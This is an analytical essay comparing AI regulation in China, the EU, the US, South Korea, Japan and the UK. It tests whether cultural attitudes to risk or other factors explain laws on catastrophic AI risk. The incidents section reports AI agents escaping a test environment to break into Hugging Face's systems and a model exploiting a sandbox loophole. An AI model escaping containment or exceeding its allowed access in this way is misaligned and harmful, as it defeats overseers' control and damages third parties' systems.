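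Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and asked separately about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats. Their main analysis combines the four answers into one score to explain support for military AI. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they think their country needs such weapons for protection.

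The same survey asked about six military uses. All nine publics, including the Chinese, American and European ones, least accepted a system that kills without human intervention. This shared view makes it harder to explain differences in the law on loss of control by national attitudes to human control.

Even widespread fear may not lead to legislation. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two, so a politician who ignores the subject risks few votes.

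The evidence on Chinese attitudes to catastrophic risk comes from small or unusual groups. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* asked students at elite universities about the most likely causes of human extinction. They ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, but strongly supported government regulation of AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Chinese and German respondents and found that the Chinese rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk. Everyone who rated that statement chose the maximum, which suggests that very few people rated it. The statement could also refer to fraud as easily as to a biological attack.

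### The difficulty of asking in China

Foreign researchers who want to run a poll in China have to work through a licensed Chinese company, and officials must approve social surveys in advance. Most rely on online panels, which contain too many well-educated city dwellers and too few older people from the countryside. The underrepresented groups probably use AI less and may feel quite differently about it.

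People may also hide their views. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, let Chinese respondents answer sensitive questions indirectly, by saying only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Support for the authorities was about 25 percentage points higher when respondents answered directly. AI is a less sensitive subject than the Communist Party, but the government promotes it as a source of growth, so enthusiasm is the safer answer. Even if 25 points of the Chinese excitement in the Ipsos figures were insincere, the remaining 58% would exceed the figure for every Western country in the table.

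Censorship can also change what people sincerely believe. According to a press report quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), posts about self-driving car crashes have disappeared from Chinese social media, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites. People who never hear about the crashes can truthfully say they are not worried. In that case, low concern is partly a result of content control, so it cannot be an independent cause of it.

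### A test with six cases

If attitudes to risk explain the law, more cautious countries should have stronger duties on catastrophic risk. The test below compares two measures of caution with those duties in China, the EU, the United States and three additional countries.

**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns labelling and the use of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and lending. But it also requires operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, subject to some further conditions, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. None of the models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's data through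 mid-2025 was Korean.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mainly supports AI development. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. Japan has an AI safety institute that publishes guidance on testing.

The United Kingdom had no general AI law in January 2026. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI, and the Online Safety Act imposes binding duties on platforms over illegal content and harm to children. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by January 2026.

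The first measure of caution is the share of people who told Ipsos that AI makes them nervous. The second is the uncertainty-avoidance index of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. A higher score is meant to show that people in a culture feel more threatened by unknown situations. Hofstede built the index from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, using questions about how often they felt tense at work, whether they thought company rules should ever be broken, and how long they planned to stay. China was not part of the original survey, and its score came later.

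The table uses a simple average for Spain, France, Italy and Germany because they share one AI law, and listing them separately would count one decision four times. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the most cautious or the strictest.

| Case | Nervous about AI | Uncertainty avoidance | Binding duty on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 47% (3) | 78 (3) | Evaluate and reduce risks, large fines (1) |
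| South Korea | 40% (4=) | 85 (2) | Assess and reduce risks, small fines (2=) |
| United States | 64% (1) | 46 (4) | Disclosure, under California's law (2=) |
| United Kingdom | 62% (2) | 35 (5) | None (4=) |
| China | 40% (4=) | 30 (6) | None that requires tests for it (4=) |
| Japan | 31% (6) | 92 (1) | None (4=) |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with binding duties is 0.36 for nervousness and 0.28 for uncertainty avoidance. With only six cases, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance.

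The results also depend heavily on which laws and countries are counted. If only federal law counts for the United States, the first correlation falls to −0.05 and the second rises to 0.37. If Japan is left out of the original ranking, the correlation for uncertainty avoidance rises to 0.79. Whether Hofstede's index looks useless or impressive can therefore depend on a single country, and Japan could well adopt binding rules in a few years.

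The two measures of caution are negatively correlated (−0.49), because Japan and South Korea score high on uncertainty avoidance but are fairly calm about AI, while Britain and the United States score low and are more worried. Hofstede himself warned that avoiding uncertainty is different from avoiding risk. People who dislike ambiguity may readily accept a familiar danger, and may welcome a technology that makes life more predictable.

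China has the lowest index score of the six, which should mean a relaxed attitude to rules, yet its standard for chatbots sets many numerical targets. France has one of the highest scores in Europe but argued in 2023 against binding rules for AI models.

### Which harm people fear

The test gives little support to the claim that cautious nations regulate catastrophic AI risk and risk-tolerant ones don't. It cannot rule out a modest influence, because six cases are too few and the measures are crude. Public surveys also record how people feel about AI, but not whether engineers report the faults they find or whether managers listen, which are part of safety culture too.

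A narrower claim is better supported, that culture affects which harms a society fears while other factors determine how much regulation follows. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory and the random sample of risks, in which Europe and the United States each led on different subjects. It also fits the answers of the Chinese respondents who want AI regulated but do not clearly care more about safety than innovation.

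But cultures share some fears. China, California and New York all introduced rules on companion chatbots within a year of one another, and sexual deepfakes have led to new law on both sides of the Atlantic. Chinese rules differ most clearly in their focus on subversion, which may reflect the party's interest in staying in power more than public fear. Culture then explains rather little, perhaps the greater European emphasis on fundamental rights and the different ways countries establish that a danger is real.

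The claim is also easy to support with circular reasoning. Someone could read the EU's AI Act, conclude that Europeans care about rights, and then use that to explain the Act. By the same reasoning, Americans would have feared catastrophic AI in 2023, when Biden introduced a reporting duty, and stopped fearing it by January 2025, when Trump revoked it.

Survey evidence only partly avoids this circularity, because laws can shape attitudes. Hampson and colleagues found the strongest support for regulation in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also the most hopeful about AI, and they suggest that people embrace a technology when they believe someone is keeping it under control. If that is also true of China, its filing system may be one reason the Chinese are so optimistic. Researchers would need surveys from before and after a new law to tell whether the attitudes or the law came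 first. They may be able to do this in South Korea, where Pew and Ipsos both asked people about AI around the time the country's Act took effect and could ask them again once the government starts to impose fines.

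## Other explanations for the difference

If national attitudes explain little about AI law, then political interests, existing institutions and recent events may explain more. A complete explanation would predict both which harms a government regulates and when it acts. Few explanations predict both, but one that predicts only the timing is still useful.

### Threats to a ruling party

A ruling party has reason to start by regulating whatever might weaken its hold on power. The Asia Society's 2024 analysis took roughly this view of China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Misuse for weapons got comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the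 laboratories' priorities.

The early rules fit this explanation well. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, explain that the CAC regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 because they could replace the officially approved top stories with whatever each user liked, and deepfakes soon after because they made invented events look real. Regulators have since relaxed slightly about chatbots. Singer and Sheehan suggest this is because a chatbot's slip reaches one user at a time, while a forbidden post about Tiananmen can go viral. Completed filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

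On this view, China is likely to impose duties on loss of control of AI once its leaders see it as a loss of their own control. There are some signs of this. Xi insists on human control of AI, which *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) links to his interest in maintaining order. When regulators restricted the agent OpenClaw in early 2026, they started with government agencies and state-owned companies. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment sees a wider shift in 2026 from regulating the content AI produces to regulating its actions, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

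The problem with this explanation is that almost any danger can threaten a ruling party. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that the party increasingly worries about public fear of losing jobs to AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a Hangzhou company that told a quality-control supervisor AI could do much of his work, then dismissed him when he refused a lower-paid post. A court found the dismissal illegal. That ruling fits the explanation, since mass unemployment could cause unrest. But if the rules against emotional dependence on chatbots also count as protecting the party, the explanation would fit almost any rule.

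A stricter version, which would be easier to test, would predict early rules only for technologies that could spread dissent or help people organise. That would explain the filing system but not the companion rules, and it implies that tests of whether AI models help with pathogens will come late. Neither version explains much in Europe or the United States, where politicians can lose office without the political system being at risk.

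### Existing agencies and legal limits

A government can act fastest through an agency it already has, and that agency tends to look for the problems it already handles. A ChinaFile contributor observes that China and the United States have both approached AI the way they regulated the internet. China built a large body of rules on information and the market, while the United States left most harms to markets, lawsuits and existing regulators.

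Chinese policy changed when the lead agency changed. Until about 2020 the science ministry led on AI. It funded research and imposed few rules, and the CAC had a marginal role. Once the CAC took over, it created a register for recommendation algorithms and later adapted it for chatbots. In 2023 the state planning agency gained influence and signed the generative AI measures directly after the CAC. The final text was softer than the CAC's draft.

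However, the party's leaders decide which agency leads. Singer and Sheehan attribute the planning agency's rise to a weak economy, which made growth more urgent than ideological control. The agencies may therefore have carried out a change in priorities that the leaders had already decided on.

Existing product-safety law explains the EU's 2021 proposal, which extended that law and sorted AI by its intended use. It is a weaker explanation for the duties that negotiators added in December 2023 for models with no particular use. The older law still influenced the remedies, since the Commission can recall a model much as authorities recall a faulty toy.

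The First Amendment limits what any American agency could do about content. It forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, and courts apply the same limit to the states. Governments can punish speech only in narrow categories, such as obscenity, true threats and incitement to imminent violence. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law requiring chatbots to uphold official values. In 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election content, on First Amendment grounds.

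The federal government's content rules stay closer to what courts allow. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, and Trump's order on ideological neutrality applies only to models the government buys.

The First Amendment explains quite well why the United States lacks Chinese-style content control, but not why California regulated catastrophic risk. It may even be an obstacle to such regulation, because it also limits laws that force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53's transparency reports. The state could reply that a summary of safety tests is factual information about a product, which governments have more freedom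 to require.

Restricting the publication of open weights raises a similar issue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. People can't read weights as an expression of ideas, as they can source code, but a developer barred from publishing a model would probably cite the case.

Export controls on access to a closed model avoid most of this difficulty, and the law authorizing them already existed. That helps explain how the Commerce Department could halt two Anthropic models within a day while Congress was still debating general rules.

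### Developers who are ahead or behind

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How Beijing saw its position in AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
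| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in key areas | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer chatbot rules, general AI law delayed |
| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Labelling rules, direction unclear |

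The generative AI measures are the best example. The CAC's April 2023 draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars organised roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu quietly lobbied, and the final text reflected many of their suggestions. Academics and companies had more influence than usual because the government badly wanted Chinese developers to catch up.

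Since 2025 the theory has made no clear prediction, because confidence in AI and the state of the economy have moved in opposite directions. Chinese ministries issued rules on companions, agents and exports in 2026 despite the weak economy, which suggests that technological confidence matters more than economic conditions. But it isn't clear how confident Beijing should be. One ChinaFile contributor thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is widening.

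The cycles also explain little about which harms regulators address first. In the crackdown years, when Beijing felt strong enough to impose almost any rule on AI, the CAC used its new powers mainly to control information. Greater confidence alone is therefore unlikely to lead to tests for dangerous capabilities.

China's lag may also mean that its developers see dangerous behaviour later than American developers do. According to Thorbecke, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American developers. This explanation would predict stronger Chinese rules as the models improve, but Chinese models have already shown some dangerous behaviour.

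California contradicts only part of the theory. If governments relax rules when their developers are behind, California should be freer to regulate because it is home to the world's leading developers, and SB 53 is consistent with that. But if governments protect their own industry, Governor Newsom should have vetoed SB 53, as he did SB 1047. Neither idea explains why the federal government, with the same companies and the same technological lead, tried to overturn state AI laws less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53.

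The European evidence points to protection of local industry. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding model rules in 2023, when they hoped to develop leading AI companies, and the compromise used a threshold that no European model had reached. Strict rules are easier to accept when foreign companies bear most of the cost. But Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold in mid-2025 included none from South Korea, Japan or Britain, and of the three only South Korea has adopted binding duties. Having no frontier developers to protect makes such rules easier to pass, but it doesn't explain why a government would want them.

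### How experts carried the idea

Ordinary voters rarely demand tests of whether AI models help people work with pathogens, so someone else must have proposed the idea to legislators. Singer and colleagues trace part of that process in China and argue that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty. If they are right, we should expect laws to name the dangers that experts emphasise, and to come soonest where experts help write them.

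In China, a small group of scientists began warning about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023, senior Chinese researchers signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which made the subject more respectable at home. In July 2024, the party's Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, followed in February 2025. Its listed address is at Tsinghua University, where several of its best-known experts work.

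The network gained a platform abroad but little power over Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think it may have influenced Xi's remarks on AI risk in April 2025. Chinese scholars can sometimes shape legislation more directly. According to ChinaFile, the jurist Zhang Xinbao led an expert draft of a privacy law in 2019 and took part in the process until the legislature adopted the final law in 2021. One of the current academic drafts of a general AI law would make developers liable for inadequate safety testing.

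In the EU, experts helped write the rules that companies now follow. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the Code of Practice. The Code covers both loss of control and CBRN weapons.

Bengio also supported SB 1047 in California. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the expert group that Fei-Fei Li helped lead gave him a milder approach based on disclosure, which shaped SB 53. Experts kept catastrophic risk on the agenda but also helped weaken the duties on developers. New York's legislators took a shorter route and replaced much of their own text with California's. In Washington, the most persuasive experts of 2026 worked for a developer, Anthropic. The company's account of its hacking model, Mythos, convinced officials who had shown little interest in earlier warnings.

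These routes help explain why texts from Beijing, Brussels and Sacramento mention similar dangers, but they explain less well which governments impose duties. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and has one of the most experienced testing institutes, but had no general AI law at the start of 2026. Access to ministers evidently does not lead to a law unless the government also wants to legislate.

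### Incidents and their consequences

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, during a cybersecurity test. The Straits Times says the sandbox was the British AI Security Institute's, but Thorbecke credits the finding to the US-based Frontier Security, so it is unclear which of them ran the test.

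If shocks drive policy, rules should follow them and address the dangers they reveal. Thorbecke credits the Hugging Face intrusion with starting the recent debate about AI safety. House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, the EU sent information requests in August, and California sued OpenAI in November. These responses came quickly and concerned the danger that had been revealed. But the EU and California were using powers they already had, and Congress had passed none of the new proposals by early December.

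Shocks with identifiable victims have led to new laws more often than those without. California's law on companion chatbots followed children's suicides, and the EU's ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes followed the Grok scandal. Banning a type of image is also easier than specifying how a laboratory should contain an AI agent that may try to escape.

The Kimi K3 test had even less visible effect on the law. In September TC260 described models that break out of test environments, but it updates its framework every September, so the timing isn't evidence that the test prompted this. Moonshot released its next major model in October.

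The same event can also push governments in opposite directions. ChatGPT led the European Parliament to propose duties for foundation models. It led the CAC to draft strict rules within five months, then led Beijing to soften them because Chinese developers had fallen behind. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that companies need better containment, but defenders of open weights can also cite it, because Hugging Face investigated it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

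The EU and California both addressed loss of control before any AI agents were known to have broken out of a test and into another company's systems. EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 on duties that cover it, and California adopted its own in 2025.

### The race between Washington and Beijing

Governments may refuse to slow their developers if they expect a rival to use the time to get ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that this fear crowds out meaningful policy in both the United States and China. If this explanation is right, the two countries will avoid duties that delay new models, while the EU, which is well behind both, will accept them more easily. The two rivals will also prefer rules that keep technology from each other.

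Both predictions fit 2026 fairly well. The strongest controls that either national government placed on frontier models that year, the American directive against Anthropic in June and the Chinese registration duty in October, concerned foreign access. Rivalry also affects safety work directly. Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so because they want the chips, but a company short of computing power does have to choose between testing one model and training the next.

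The theory explains the timing less well. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer, so they predate the reporting duty Biden imposed in 2023. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that Beijing's concern about safety was rising even though it remained tied to geopolitical competition.

The dispute over "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development, shows how rivalry can get in the way. In June and July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media covered the statements, but the government did not respond officially, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

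On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay setting out a plan to slow AI development. He wanted cooperation with China but also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a Cold War script.

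The contrast between the summer and September suggests that Beijing objected mainly to the plan to hold China back. Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion. They found more scepticism than outright rejection in China's technology and policy circles, where many doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. Some influential policy experts privately expressed interest in pacing. But Amodei's essay was also more detailed than the earlier statements and appeared less than two weeks before a summit, so it might have drawn an official reply anyway.

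American leaders were no keener to slow AI development. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) concluded that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Each government could thus point to the other as a reason not to slow down.

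The two governments did hold their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the Washington summit of 23–25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. ABC News described the summit as having no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

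A hotline also works only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a crisis call from the Pentagon during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

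None of these agreements requires a developer to test or delay a model. The two governments cooperated where doing so slowed neither of them down, as the theory would predict. But rivals can still agree to useful limits. Graylin cites the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between navies that expected to remain adversaries.

### Choice of harm, timing and overlap

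The explanations are useful for different parts of the pattern, and each has at least one case that it handles badly.

| Explanation | Choice of harm | Timing | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party survival | Good for China's political content rules | Fair for the early rules | Rules on emotional dependence |
| Existing agencies and legal limits | Good for content control and export controls | Helps explain speed | The EU's model duties, agreed in 2023 |
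| Developers' position | Poor | Good for China until 2024 | Washington and California in 2025 |
| Expert networks | Good for the catastrophic risks that texts name | Poor | Britain |
| Shocks | Good when there are visible victims | Good for bills and investigations | SB 53, signed before the 2026 incidents |
| Rivalry | Helps explain controls on foreign access | Poor | The US reporting duty of 2023 |

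Several of these causes occur together, which makes them hard to separate. In China, party survival and the choice of agency both predict content control, because the party gave the CAC that job. In the United States and China, rivalry coincides with the wish to protect leading developers, since most frontier models come from these two countries. Expert advice and shocks also overlap, since Mythos came as a shock and officials learned what it could do from Anthropic's experts.

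Comparing more cases would help, but too few exist for a proper statistical test. If each of the six causes is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and China, the EU, California, New York and the US federal government can cover at most five. California and New York are also not independent cases.

Some future events could distinguish between these causes better than another survey of existing laws. If a European developer reached the frontier and the EU then relaxed its duties, protection of industry would be a better explanation than rivalry with China. If China's commerce or industry ministry required tests of whether models can help with weapons, while the CAC kept testing for content, that would be good evidence that the choice of agency matters in its own right.
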